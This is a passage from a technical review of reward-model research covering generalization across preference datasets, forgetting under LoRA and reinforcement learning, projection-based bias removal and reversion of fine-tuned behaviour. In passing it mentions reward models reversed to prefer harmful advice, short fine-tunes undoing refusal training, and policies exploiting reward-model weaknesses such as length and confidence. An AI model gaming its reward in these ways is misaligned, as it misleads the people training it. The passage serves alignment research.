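When a reward model trained on one kind of preference judges other kinds badly, drift is an obvious possible cause, but the model may also have learned shortcuts that work only on its training data.

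### Trained on one dataset, tested on others

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) trained reward models on one preference dataset and tested them on others. Three of the datasets concern helpfulness (Anthropic Helpful, HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback) and three concern harmlessness (Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL). The paper tested each model only on datasets from the same group as its training data, so the results don't show what training on helpfulness does to judgments of harm.

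The student, a model with eight billion weights, learned only from labels produced by a weaker teacher, a reward model with one to two billion. The teacher was trained on half of each dataset with its original labels, and then labelled the other half for the student. This setup imitates a future in which people have to supervise models more capable than themselves.

Three measures compare the student with its teacher, in percentage points of accuracy:

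raw gain = student − teacher, on the training dataset's test set

out-of-distribution gain = student − teacher, on a dataset neither was trained on

net transfer score = out-of-distribution gain − any loss on the training dataset

If a student beats its teacher by 8 points on an unseen dataset but falls 2 points behind on the training dataset, its net transfer score is 6. The table shows the accuracies used to calculate these measures for models trained on HelpSteer3. "Confidence-based" training pushes the student toward its own confident predictions, even when they differ from the teacher's labels, and "anchored" training adds a penalty on drift.

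| Trained on HelpSteer3 | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama teacher | 74.0 | 53.0 | 63.9 |
| Llama student, ordinary | 75.7 | 54.4 | 68.7 |
| Llama student, confidence-based | 71.9 | 61.0 | 71.5 |
| Llama student, anchored | 77.6 | 61.2 | 71.8 |
| Llama, original labels | 79.3 | 61.0 | 73.5 |
| Qwen teacher | 75.7 | 59.4 | 67.4 |
| Qwen student, ordinary | 72.7 | 59.4 | 67.6 |
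| Qwen student, confidence-based | 73.4 | 57.9 | 71.8 |
| Qwen student, anchored | 76.1 | 56.8 | 72.1 |
| Qwen, original labels | 79.2 | 58.4 | 71.9 |

The ordinary Llama student beat its teacher on HelpSteer3 but scored 54.4% on Anthropic Helpful, not far above chance. A Llama model of the same size trained on Anthropic Helpful's own labels scores 72.6% there. Training on harmlessness data also transferred poorly. After training on Anthropic Harmless, the ordinary Llama student beat its teacher by 3.1 points on that dataset but showed no improvement over it on RAIL.

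However, the ordinary student scored below its teacher in only one of 24 combinations of model, training dataset and unseen dataset, and by just 0.04 points. Both did badly on unseen datasets, which is a larger problem. On average, ordinary students scored 6.4 points below a model trained on the unseen dataset's own labels. Training them on the original labels instead of the teacher's would have closed only 1.2 points of that gap.

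All these students started as language models with new scalar heads, so they had no earlier reward-model preferences to lose. The experiment measures how far newly learned preferences generalize to other kinds of judgments, which is related to but different from how well a reward model keeps its existing preferences when fine-tuned.

### Holding the internal states in place

Le and colleagues suspected that training on one dataset moves the internal states towards features that are useful only there. Their remedy, representation anchoring, keeps a frozen copy of the language model from before preference training and penalises the student for moving away from it. For each response, the penalty is

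D = average over the response's tokens of ‖h − h₀‖² / d

where h is the student's final-layer state at a token, h₀ is the frozen copy's state at the same token, and d is the number of dimensions. Training minimises the preference loss plus λ times the sum of D for the two responses, with λ = 0.0001. The frozen copy is needed only during training, which takes about 14% longer.

Anchoring raised the Llama student's accuracy on Anthropic Helpful from 54.4% to 61.2%. It beat ordinary training in 17 of the 24 combinations and did worse in the other seven, with an average improvement of 0.9 points. Some of the individual differences are small enough to be noise. The clearest failure is Qwen trained on HelpSteer3, where anchoring lowered accuracy on Anthropic Helpful to 56.8%, below both the teacher and the ordinary student. Changing the penalty's strength and the layer did not fix this. Even when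 trained on the original labels, Qwen scored below its teacher on that dataset.

These results support the claim that drift contributes to the problem, but not that it is the main cause. Raising the weight of the drift penalty, λ, a hundredfold kept the states closer to the original but lowered the Llama student's accuracy on Anthropic Helpful from 61.2% to 58.2%. Le and colleagues attribute this to a tradeoff, since a model that is kept too close to the original can't learn the task. That is reasonable, but it means that the amount of drift alone doesn't predict transfer. Confidence-based training also reached 61.0% on Anthropic Helpful without any drift penalty, although it lost accuracy on HelpSteer3.

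A test of the models' states gives better evidence. The researchers froze the trained Llama models, fitted a new linear classifier to their states using HelpSteer3's original labels, and tested it on the other datasets. On Anthropic Helpful, the classifier scored 60.0% with the anchored states and 55.1% with the ordinary ones, so anchoring preserved something useful in the states. But on UltraFeedback the difference was only 0.9 points.

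The datasets also differ in ways that no penalty on internal states could reconcile. HelpSteer3's preferred responses average 389 tokens, while Anthropic Helpful's average 56. Humans labelled both datasets, whereas GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback. If the labels in two datasets conflict, a model that has learned one set perfectly will fail on the other. Le and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments can't separate these causes.

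Anchoring could be useful for a small fine-tune because it needs a copy of the earlier model but none of its training data. The frozen copy would be the finished reward model, a case the researchers did not test. The penalty also applies only to the text used in the fine-tune, so if a company trains on legal summaries, nothing directly prevents the model's states for medical advice from changing.

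### Shortcuts that work on one dataset

Even without drift, a reward model can do well on its training dataset for reasons that don't apply elsewhere. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked for such reasons by measuring how much a model's judgment of each preference pair depends on having trained on it. They used 57,900 pairs from PRISM, the collection from which Bhatia and colleagues took their prompts, and 137,000 from another collection, Community. For each collection, they trained a one-billion-weight Llama reward model 25 times on different subsets. Every pair was in 20 of the subsets and missing from five. Its memorisation score is

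average P(chosen over rejected) when trained on the pair − the same average when not

Suppose models trained on a pair give its chosen response an average probability of 0.9, and models not trained on it give an average of 0.4. The score is the difference, 0.5, so the first group ranks the pair correctly only because they were trained on it. If both averages are 0.9, the score is zero, and the models can judge the pair from what they learned elsewhere.

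The researchers then tested which features of the pairs predicted these numbers. In PRISM, where 21 language models wrote the responses, one of the strongest predictors was which model had written each response. The reward models had learned to favour the style of certain language models, so they had to memorise the pairs in which a person preferred a response from a less favoured one. In Community, a single model wrote all the responses to a given prompt, so the reward models couldn't use this shortcut. They instead memorised pairs from users with at most secondary education, nearly all of whom had joined in a second wave of recruitment. These users did not differ from the others in their English or their topics, so the reward models seem to have picked up on how the dataset was assembled.

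The reward models also relied too much on length and compliance. On unfamiliar pairs, they tended to prefer the longer response and the one that did what the user asked. They handled exceptions, such as a good short answer or a justified refusal, mainly by memorising them. Fine-tuning a reward model on pairs where the better answer happens to be longer may therefore strengthen its general preference for length and so change how it judges refusals, even though the pairs contain nothing about refusals.

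This could also explain some of the failures that Le and colleagues found. The preferred response is the longer one in 56% to 59% of pairs in their helpfulness datasets, but in only 34% to 43% of pairs in their harmlessness datasets. If a model learned from helpfulness data to prefer longer responses, it would usually pick the wrong response on harmlessness data, even if its internal states had hardly changed.

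Verhoeven and colleagues caution that their results are associations, and the estimates are noisy because there were only five held-out models per pair. They studied first-time preference training, so their results do not show how much a finished reward model would memorise from a small fine-tune. Pairs that people had ranked by a wide margin were among those the models memorised most. In a finished model, the Bradley–Terry weighting would limit this memorisation for pairs where the model already agrees with the label.

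### Removing the part of an update that conflicts with old data

Another way to protect earlier judgments is to check each weight update against the old data. *HPSv3++* (2026) describes this for a reward model that scores images made from text prompts. The previous version, HPSv3, was trained mainly on images from older generators and judged images from newer ones poorly. The researchers trained it further on 191,466 new pairs of images from a recent generator, Qwen-Image. Some pairs were labeled for how well the images follow the prompt and others for how good they look. The researchers treated this as continual learning, in which a model must learn new tasks without losing old ones.

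At every step, the training program computes one gradient from a batch of new pairs, g(new), and another from a batch of old pairs, g(old). If their dot product is positive, the two agree and the program uses g(new) unchanged. Otherwise, it uses

g(projected) = g(new) − [g(new) · g(old) / ‖g(old)‖²] g(old)

For example, a model with two weights might have g(new) = (1, −3) and g(old) = (1, 1), whose dot product is −2. Gradient descent subtracts η times g(new) from the weights, where η is a small number. This changes the old loss by about −η times the dot product, or +2η, so the update would make old judgments slightly worse. The squared length of g(old) is 2, so the formula adds g(old) to g(new) once, which gives (2, −2). The dot product of this new vector with g(old) is zero, so to a first approximation the old loss no longer changes. The new loss still falls by about 8η, compared with 10η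 without the projection.

After this training, accuracy on the old test set fell from 77.6% to 76.5%. On the new pairs, accuracy rose from 67.2% to 74.7% for looks and from 67.4% to 79.8% for following the prompt. The standard deviation of scores for groups of images from an older generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, changed little, from 3.53 to 3.65, whereas Puri and Prakash's fine-tunes greatly reduced score margins.

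It is unclear how much of this is due to the projection, because *HPSv3++* doesn't report the same training without it. The learning rate was very low and the model saw each new pair only once, which may have been enough to preserve most of the old accuracy. The guarantee is only approximate, since the optimiser rescales the gradient afterwards and each batch is only a sample of the old data. The method also needs the old preference pairs (285,000 here), which people who download a finished reward model often don't have.

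A second round of training shows that narrow labels can also improve other judgments. The only labelled preference pairs in that round were about how images looked, but accuracy at judging how well images followed the prompt rose from 79.8% to 88.1%, and accuracy on the old test set rose from 76.5% to 86.7%. The model also trained on unlabelled images, with a loss that ranked some generators' images above others'. Some of the gain on the old test set may come from recognising which generator made an image, much as the text reward models recognised which language model wrote a response. That can't explain the gain on prompt following, because a single generator made all the images in that test.

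### New directions that LoRA adds to the weights

A common view is that LoRA causes less forgetting than training all the weights. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) confirmed this for single fine-tunes, even when both methods reached the same accuracy on the new task. The paper also found that LoRA changes the weights in a distinctive way that can cause more forgetting.

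The analysis uses singular value decomposition, which expresses a weight matrix as a sum of parts σ u vᵀ. Each part responds to one input direction, v, and produces output along one direction, u, with strength given by the singular value σ. An intruder dimension is a strong output direction in the fine-tuned matrix that resembles none of the original ones, meaning that its cosine with each of them is below a chosen threshold, such as 0.5.

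LoRA introduced many intruder dimensions in LLaMA2-7B models trained on code or mathematics, and in a smaller model, RoBERTa, trained on six classification tasks. Full fine-tuning introduced almost none, because it made small adjustments to existing directions. To test whether intruders cause forgetting, the researchers weakened only the strongest one in each matrix. In one LLaMA2-7B model trained on mathematics, reducing these intruders to 30% of their strength removed a third of the forgetting and lowered accuracy on the new task by 0.1%. When they weakened original directions of similar strength instead, forgetting increased.

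This is good evidence of cause but weaker evidence that the earlier abilities were merely masked. An intruder consists largely of the adapter's own update, so weakening it resembles partly switching the adapter off. Finding the intruder also requires the original weights.

Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in sequence, merging the LoRA update into the weights after each. Every task added more intruder dimensions, and performance on earlier tasks fell faster than with full fine-tuning, especially at low ranks. A reward model could deteriorate in the same way if a company adapted it to legal summaries, then medical advice, then customer service. Keeping a separate adapter for each use avoids this accumulation.

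LoRA can also forget more than full fine-tuning after a single task if the learning rate is high, so the common view that LoRA forgets less holds only for moderate settings.

### When an intruder appears

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, derived a formula for how strong an update must be before an intruder appears. Let σ₁(sBA) be the largest singular value of the LoRA update, including its scaling factor. The update produces an intruder when someone multiplies it by more than

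m* = θ / σ₁(sBA)

where θ depends only on the original weight matrix. If θ is 6 and the update's largest singular value is 4, then m* is 1.5, so the layer has no intruder at normal strength but would have one if the update were half as strong again. If m* is below 1, the layer should already have one.

For a square matrix with singular values σ₁, σ₂, … σₚ, the threshold is

θ = 1 / φ(z), where φ(z) = average over i of z / (z² − σᵢ²)

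and z is slightly larger than σ₁. If nearly all the other singular values were close to zero, φ(z) would be about 1/z, and the update would have to be about as strong as the strongest original direction. Larger singular values elsewhere in the matrix raise φ and lower the threshold. The derivation assumes that the update points in a random direction relative to the original ones. Real updates produce intruders at somewhat lower strengths than predicted, typically by a factor of 1.2 to 1.5.

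Xie and Alanwar tested the formula on 18 adapters. Its prediction was within a factor of two of the measured threshold in 82% of the layers. Giving every layer its adapter's median measured threshold would score 83%, although this requires measuring the thresholds first. The formula is more useful for distinguishing layers that have an intruder from layers that don't. Given one of each, it ranked them correctly about 89% of the time.

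The threshold also helps explain why full fine-tuning avoids intruders. In the Qwen and Llama models that the researchers trained, full fine-tuning spread the update over more than 300 directions, and the strongest of these reached less than 1% of the threshold. LoRA concentrates its update in a few directions, so some can cross the threshold.

Crossing the threshold does more harm than the size of the update alone would suggest. In a Mistral model, doubling the update only in layers predicted to be above the threshold raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, from 4.9 to 9,340. An update of the same total size in the other layers raised it to 39. But in Qwen and Llama models, the difference was only a factor of about 1.5.

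The same LoRA recipe at rank 256 produced intruders in 91% of Mistral's layers and none of OLMo-2's, so a setting that is safe for one base model may damage another. Halving the learning rate, a simple remedy, cut forgetting in Mistral by 76%, compared with 62% for limiting each layer's update according to the formula.

None of these experiments used a reward model that scores responses. Xie and Alanwar's adapters also trained for 1,000 updates, compared with 63 in Puri and Prakash's fine-tunes, and intruders grow as training continues. The fine-tuning that reversed a Llama reward model's preferences also reversed them when all the weights were trained, which normally produces almost no intruders. So intruders are probably not necessary for a reversal, and a low count wouldn't show that a reward model's values had been preserved.

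### Whether reinforcement learning forgets less

Developers can also train generative reward models with reinforcement learning. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning by training a three-billion-parameter Qwen language model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. At equal accuracy on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning lost much less performance on unrelated benchmarks.

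Their explanation rests on KL divergence, a measure of how far one model's output probabilities are from another's. With either method, the trained model forgot more the further it had moved from the original on the new task. Reinforcement learning reinforces answers the model already produces, so it tends to find a solution close to the original model. Supervised training can pull the model towards any set of correct answers, including ones very different from its own. In a small image-classification task, the researchers could calculate the correct labels closest to the original model's outputs. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning's advantage comes from the answers used in training rather than from the algorithm.

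In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) challenged the idea that reinforcement learning is naturally resistant to forgetting. They trained models that handle both images and text on five recent reasoning tasks, one after another. The table gives a four-billion-weight Qwen model's average accuracy over the tasks, measured right after it learned each task and again at the end of the sequence. GSPO is a relative of GRPO.

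| Training method | Right after learning | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8 | 40.3 |
| GRPO | 59.3 | 48.5 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 58.7 | 52.2 |
| GSPO | 70.1 | 55.9 |
| The researchers' own method | 69.7 | 67.3 |

Reinforcement learning caused some forgetting, but less than supervised training did, so the two studies agree on the ranking. They disagree about what to measure. Luo and colleagues prove that the drop in performance on an earlier task is limited by how far the model's outputs on that task have moved. Movement on the new task reliably indicates forgetting only when the tasks are similar. They conclude that the usual KL penalty, computed on new data, doesn't reliably prevent forgetting, although it helped in the model shown here. Their method penalises changes to the weights that moved most during earlier tasks. Shenfeld and colleagues used no KL penalty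 in their experiments, so the penalty's failure elsewhere doesn't contradict their results.

For generative reward models, any advantage of reinforcement learning probably depends on how much the model writes. Many lines of reasoning can lead to a correct verdict, and reinforcement learning can find one close to what the model would have written anyway. If the model outputs only "A" or "B", each pair has only one correct answer, which leaves much less room for a solution closer to the original model. If that answer contradicts an earlier preference, as in the pairs that favoured harmful advice, either method has to change the preference to earn the reward.

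## Attempts to remove a known bias from a finished reward model

Several research groups have tried to change one unwanted preference in a reward model without affecting the others. They have mostly targeted biases of style, such as a preference for long answers. These are easier to study than values because researchers can vary the length of an answer while keeping it correct.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models for five biases and tried to correct the biases without retraining the models. Three are from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series and share a training pipeline. Two of these are the eight-billion-weight Llama and Qwen models that Puri and Prakash reversed with harmful pairs, and the third is a Qwen model with 0.6 billion weights. The other two are a Llama model that Malik and colleagues trained at the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI)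 and an older OpenAssistant model built on DeBERTa, a small language model.

### Correct answers that lose points for length

For the length test, the researchers prepared three answers to each of a set of school mathematics problems: a wrong one, a correct one of similar length (about 170 words), and a verbose rewrite of the correct one (about 480 words). A reward model should score the correct answer above the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer is short or verbose. The table gives the percentage of problems on which the model scored the correct answer higher, before and after the correction.

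| Reward model | Concise, before | Verbose, before | Concise, after | Verbose, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | 45.8 | 46.6 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 78.9 | 75.9 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 84.5 | 81.4 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 81.9 | 75.5 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 75.3 | 69.8 |

DeBERTa has the well-known bias towards long answers, while the four newer models are biased against them. The AllenAI model loses 25 points when the correct answer is verbose. Fein and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection, since the developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has compared the same models with and without the curation.

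The Skywork Llama model's scores still rise with length on RewardBench 2 (a rank correlation of 0.27), so the curation did not simply reverse the preference for longer responses. Puri and Prakash found a similar correlation on advice. A single number for length bias would not show that the model penalises a padded mathematics solution but tends to score longer responses higher elsewhere, perhaps because they are often better.

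### Finding a direction and projecting it out

The correction has three steps. First, the researchers run the reward model on verbose and concise correct answers to the same problems and record the internal state at the last token, just before the scalar head. Next, they average the states in each group, subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to length one:

p = (m⁺ − m⁻) / ‖m⁺ − m⁻‖

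Here m⁺ is the average for verbose answers and m⁻ the average for concise ones. Finally, whenever the model scores a response, they subtract the part of its state h that lies along p:

h′ = h − α (p · h) p

Setting α = 1 removes the whole component along p, which is null-space projection. To correct several biases at once, the researchers make the bias directions perpendicular to each other and subtract the component along each.

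When the score is a plain dot product with the scalar head w, the projection has the same effect as replacing the head, because

w · h′ = (w − α (w · p) p) · h

With α = 1, the new head is perpendicular to p, so the verbose and concise examples that defined p get the same average score, whichever group scored higher before. The same procedure can therefore correct either a preference for length or a penalty on it.

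Suppose the internal state has two coordinates, correctness and length, and the head is (2, 1). A short correct answer at (1, 0) scores 2, and a long wrong answer at (0, 3) scores 3. If the verbose and concise examples differ only in length, p is (0, 1) and the new head is (2, 0). The correct answer then still scores 2, and the wrong one scores 0.

If the verbose examples were also more often correct, p might be (0.6, 0.8). Then w · p is 2, and the new head is (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). The weight on correctness falls from 2 to 0.8, and length now lowers the score. A long correct answer at (1, 3) scores −1, while a short wrong one at (0, 0) scores 0. Fein and colleagues used correct answers in both groups because a careless choice of examples can reverse a bias in this way.

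In the experiment, the projection closed most of the gap for three of the four newer models. The small gain for the Skywork Llama model was not statistically significant. DeBERTa's accuracy on verbose answers fell to about chance, so its earlier 83.7% had come from the length of the answers and not from recognising correct solutions.

### Hedged answers, answer order and general accuracy

The researchers also put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of correct answers. The models then ranked these answers above plainly stated wrong ones less often, by an average of 22.6 percentage points. (The paper prints "22.6%", but its figures for individual models, from 9.4 to 30.6, are in points.) After the projection, each model's average penalty was between −3.6 and 1.8 points.

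Removing this bias also exposed a more sensible preference. On general-knowledge questions, the Skywork Llama model originally scored the plain version of a correct answer above the hedged version almost every time, both where it had ranked the correct answer above the wrong one (99.7%) and where it had ranked it below (98.6%). After the projection, these figures fell to 65.4% and 33.7%, so the model now favoured hedging mainly where it had ranked the wrong answer higher. The projection adds no information, so the strong preference for plain statements may have been hiding this preference. A selection effect could explain part of the difference, though. If a plain correct answer happens to get an unusually low score, the model is more likely to rank it below the wrong answer, and any variant of it is likely to score higher.

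Results for answer order were mixed. When the question listed the possible answers, the Skywork Llama model's accuracy in mathematics differed by 24.3 points depending on whether the correct one came first or last. The projection reduced the difference only to 19.1 points.

Combining the length, position and hedging corrections hardly changed general accuracy, which fell from 70.1% to 69.3% on RewardBench 2, averaged over the five models. The researchers tested whether any loss was smaller than five points. That is a lenient standard, because three of the four models that Puri and Prakash had trained to prefer harmful advice also lost less than five points on this benchmark.

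Removing the hedging direction cut the Skywork Llama model's average margin on RewardBench 2 from 20.2 points to 5.2, but lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points. About three quarters of the margin therefore lay along a direction that the researchers built from a single hedging phrase, so that direction evidently represents much more than hedging. With a fixed KL penalty, training against the corrected scores would change a language model much less than training against the original ones.

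### What varies with the base model

The two larger Skywork models allow a comparison between base models at similar size.

| Measurement | Skywork Llama 8B | Skywork Qwen 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost when the correct answer is verbose | 7.5 points | 13.9 points |
| Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged | 27.1 points | 23.1 points |
| Accuracy gap between first and last position, mathematics | 24.3 points | 7.5 points |
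| Agreement with a user's wrong suggestion | 31% | 24% |
| Share of the average margin along the hedging direction | 74% | 28% |
| Correlation of preferred confidence label with correctness, before | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| The same, after full projection | 0.13 | 0.39 |

The last two rows come from a test in which the researchers appended "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to an answer and measured whether the reward model's preference for higher confidence correlated with getting the question right. Full projection doubled the correlation for Qwen but removed most of it for Llama, although both reward models came from the same pipeline. Half strength (α = 0.5) improved the correlation for Qwen and left Llama's unchanged. At α = 1.5, which reverses the direction's sign, both correlations vanished.

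Most biases run in the same direction in both models but differ in strength. Size can matter as much as the base model. The small Skywork Qwen model agrees with wrong suggestions 43% of the time, so the two Qwen models differ more from each other on this measure than the larger one differs from Llama. There is only one reward model for each combination, so the comparison can't show how much of any difference is due to chance.

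### Biases that resist removal

Sycophancy here means scoring an answer higher because the user suggested it. The researchers kept only questions whose answers a reward model ranked correctly without a suggestion, then added "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong option. The models switched to the wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time.

Projecting out an "agreement" direction did not solve this. On one set of reasoning tasks, it reduced the larger Qwen model's agreement with wrong suggestions from 36.5% to 16.0%. But it also reduced how often a correct suggestion led the model to correctly answer a question it would have got wrong, from 57.0% to 16.8%. In mathematics, it made the AllenAI model more sycophantic. In most of the models, linear classifiers could barely tell agreement with a right suggestion from agreement with a wrong one. The projection probably failed because the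 models represent the two in much the same way, so a single direction contains both.

Fein and colleagues also class sensitivity to writing style as resistant to removal. For each of ten language models, they measured how typical each response was of that model relative to the others, and compared this with the reward. All five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. The two larger Skywork models favored and penalized almost the same styles, and neither scored text typical of its own model family much higher, so training data probably matters more here than the base model. Some of the correlation may also reflect quality, if text typical of a better model is better text.

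The evidence that style resists correction is weaker than the evidence that sycophancy does. The researchers report no attempt to project style out of the scores. In a separate test, removing one direction reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at detecting style to near chance in four of the five models.

### When the pressure moves to another bias

A correction can work on the targeted bias and still do harm, because a language model trained on the corrected reward may exploit another weakness instead. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, name this effect and test for it. They trained a three-billion-weight Llama language model with GRPO for 600 steps, using the Skywork Llama reward model and subtracting a penalty for length:

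reward = r(x, y) − λ × (number of tokens) / 100

They used three values of λ and four random seeds for each.

| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length, tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

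The penalty shortened responses as intended, and multiple-choice accuracy held. On open questions, the model became less accurate and slightly more confident. Training without the penalty had neither effect, so the penalty caused the harm. The 95% interval for the 41% figure is wide (29% to 52%) but lies below the interval for λ = 0. Sycophancy did not change significantly.

The researchers' explanation is that hedging takes words and the reward model already scores it lower, so a length penalty pushes the language model towards short, confident claims. The evidence for the harm is stronger than the evidence for this explanation. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, of which 15 came from lower accuracy and only 4 from higher confidence. A model trained to be brief might instead do less of the work needed to reach a correct answer. Lamparth and colleagues did not test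 whether the trained model relied more on confidence to earn reward, and they used one language model, one reward model and one set of prompts. The reward model stayed fixed in this experiment, and only the language model trained against it changed.

Removing the reward for one feature can change the training pressure on another, even when the reward for the second feature stays the same. Suppose a language model's responses vary in length and confidence, both normally distributed with variance 1 and correlation ρ. If the reward adds one point per unit of each, and the KL penalty has weight 1, the best trained model has an average length and confidence of 1 + ρ each, measured from the starting averages. If a correction removes the reward for length, average length becomes ρ and average confidence becomes 1.

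| Correlation ρ in the starting model | Confidence before the correction | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

When confident responses tend to be short, the reward for length suppresses confidence, and removing that reward doubles the gain in confidence. When confident responses tend to be long, confidence falls instead. The reward model and the correction are the same in all three rows. Lamparth and colleagues use a similar setting to prove that no score on a fixed test set can be used to predict whether a correction will succeed, shift the pressure elsewhere or overshoot, because the outcome also depends on the language model being trained.

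They found a practical case in a published method by Zeyu Huang and colleagues, which fits a curve of score against length and subtracts it from the score. Across all prompts together, the average size of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-N sampling compares responses to the same prompt, and within prompts the average size rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. For the larger Qwen model, the within-prompt correlation went from 0.07 to −0.14, so the correction reversed the bias.

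Null-space projection did better in the same test, which picked the best of 64 responses. The average size of the within-prompt correlation with length fell to 0.04. In a length-adjusted comparison, the responses chosen with the correction beat those chosen without it for four of the five reward models. For the AllenAI model, they won only 46.2% of the time, although its correlation with length had moved closer to zero. The researchers did not measure confidence or sycophancy in the chosen responses, so even the four successes may include some substitution. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with enough evidence to rule it out.

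### Projection compared with retraining

Other methods edit the network earlier than the scalar head. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break internal states into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They switched off ten features that respond to formatting. This raised accuracy by an average of 7.3 points across six Llama-based reward models on items where the wrong answer had the more attractive style. Although the autoencoders had been trained on the base language model, they reconstructed the reward models' first ten layers well, but failed in later ones. Preference training therefore seems to have left the early layers, where most formatting features lie, largely unchanged. That may help explain why about 100 pairs were enough to make a reward model prefer lists.

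Correcting several biases at once is less predictable. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) held neurons linked to five style biases at typical activity levels. Most changes in accuracy were small. Both reward models became slightly less accurate on items where the better response had fewer paragraphs, and they suspect that the corrections interfere with each other.

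Retraining can have much larger side effects. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) estimated how each of 74,508 preference pairs affected a Gemma reward model's reliance on style, then trained a new model with the pairs reweighted. Accuracy rose by 14.2 points where style favoured the wrong answer and fell by 14.0 points where it favoured the right one, while the overall score hardly changed. Accuracy fell much further, from 96.3% to 52.2%, on harmless requests where the right response was the longer or more formatted one. The wrong response to such a request is a refusal, which is usually short, so correcting for length also weakened the model's preference for helping. The researchers traced most of this drop to a small group of training pairs in which the rejected response was a short refusal. A more detailed target, set separately for each subject, reduced the overall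 drop where style favoured the right answer to 5.6 points, but produced a smaller gain where style favoured the wrong one.

Unlike a fine-tune, a projection before the scalar head cannot change how the network processes text. With α = 1, the projection also stops at zero, while preference training can go past zero and create the opposite bias. But the projection leaves most of the computation that produces the bias in place. After one direction was removed, a linear classifier could still separate verbose from concise answers somewhat better than chance in the larger Skywork models and considerably better than chance in the small one.

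The length bias could return if someone fine-tuned the corrected model on unrelated pairs whose chosen responses happened to be longer, because training on those pairs would turn the reward head back towards length. Keeping the projection as a permanent step would prevent this, but training could still move information about length into other directions. Nobody has yet tested whether fine-tuning a corrected reward model on unrelated pairs brings back its old bias.

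## Fine-tuned behaviour that gives way to pretrained behaviour

Language models often return to earlier behaviour after further training. For example, developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, but a short further fine-tune, even on harmless data, can undo much of that training. This return, called reversion, is the main evidence that fine-tuning masks what a model learned before. Two influential explanations are that fine-tuning makes only shallow additions to the model's older abilities, and that the influence of the older, much larger training set keeps moving the model back towards its earlier behaviour.

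### A counting task with a known procedure

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* that fine-tuning usually leaves a model's existing abilities in place and adds a small transformation on top, which they call a wrapper. They built small models whose abilities they could specify, because nobody knows exactly which procedures a commercial chatbot has learned.

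Their main models had about three million weights and were trained on strings of letters, each preceded by an instruction. One instruction was to count how often the letter a occurs in the last 40 positions. The researchers then fine-tuned the model to count b instead. In the most revealing version, the letter to count during pretraining had been a 999 times in 1,000, and every fine-tuning string contained exactly one more b than a. The model could therefore get the right answer by counting the a's, as before, and adding one.

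The model learned this shortcut. After 10,000 updates at the lowest of three learning rates, it counted the letter b correctly in 99.9% of test strings where the link between the letters held, and in none where it didn't. Its accuracy at counting the letter a fell from 100% to 2.3%, so anyone testing only its answers would have concluded that it had lost the old skill.

A simple classifier could still recover the number of a's from the model's internal states. Deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored much of the old skill and damaged the new one. The researchers chose those neurons by estimating which deletions would most reduce errors at counting a's. The old task therefore guided the search, but deleting a few neurons could hardly have created the ability to count.

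Jain and colleagues also trained the fine-tuned model to count a again. When pretraining had included plenty of practice at counting b, the old skill returned within 100 to 1,000 updates. In the version with the shortcut, it took about 3,000. A comparison model that first learned to count b and then a needed about 4,500 updates and a higher learning rate, so the old skill clearly gave the fine-tuned model a head start. But the paper's summary, that the skill revives after "only a few gradient steps", understates the roughly 3,000 updates needed in the shortcut version, each on a batch of 96 strings.

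The researchers also suppressed the correct answer directly, by training some models to give the number of b's when asked for the number of a's. These models relearned the correct answer about as efficiently as the others. Of the counting experiments, this one is most similar to training a reward model on reversed labels.

### Stories with a twist

The same researchers repeated the test on language models with 91 million weights that wrote children's stories. The models had learned to include a plot twist on request, and the researchers fine-tuned them in three ways to stop doing so. They then retrained the models on stories with twists, along with a control model whose earlier training data contained no twists. They used a classifier to count how many of the generated stories contained a twist.

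| Fine-tuning before the retraining | At the start | 30 updates | 300 updates | 3,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories without twists | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| The same, some with a false "twist" label | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| The same, foreshadowing relabelled as "twist" | 31% | 88% | 50% | 75% |
| None (control that never saw a twist) | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

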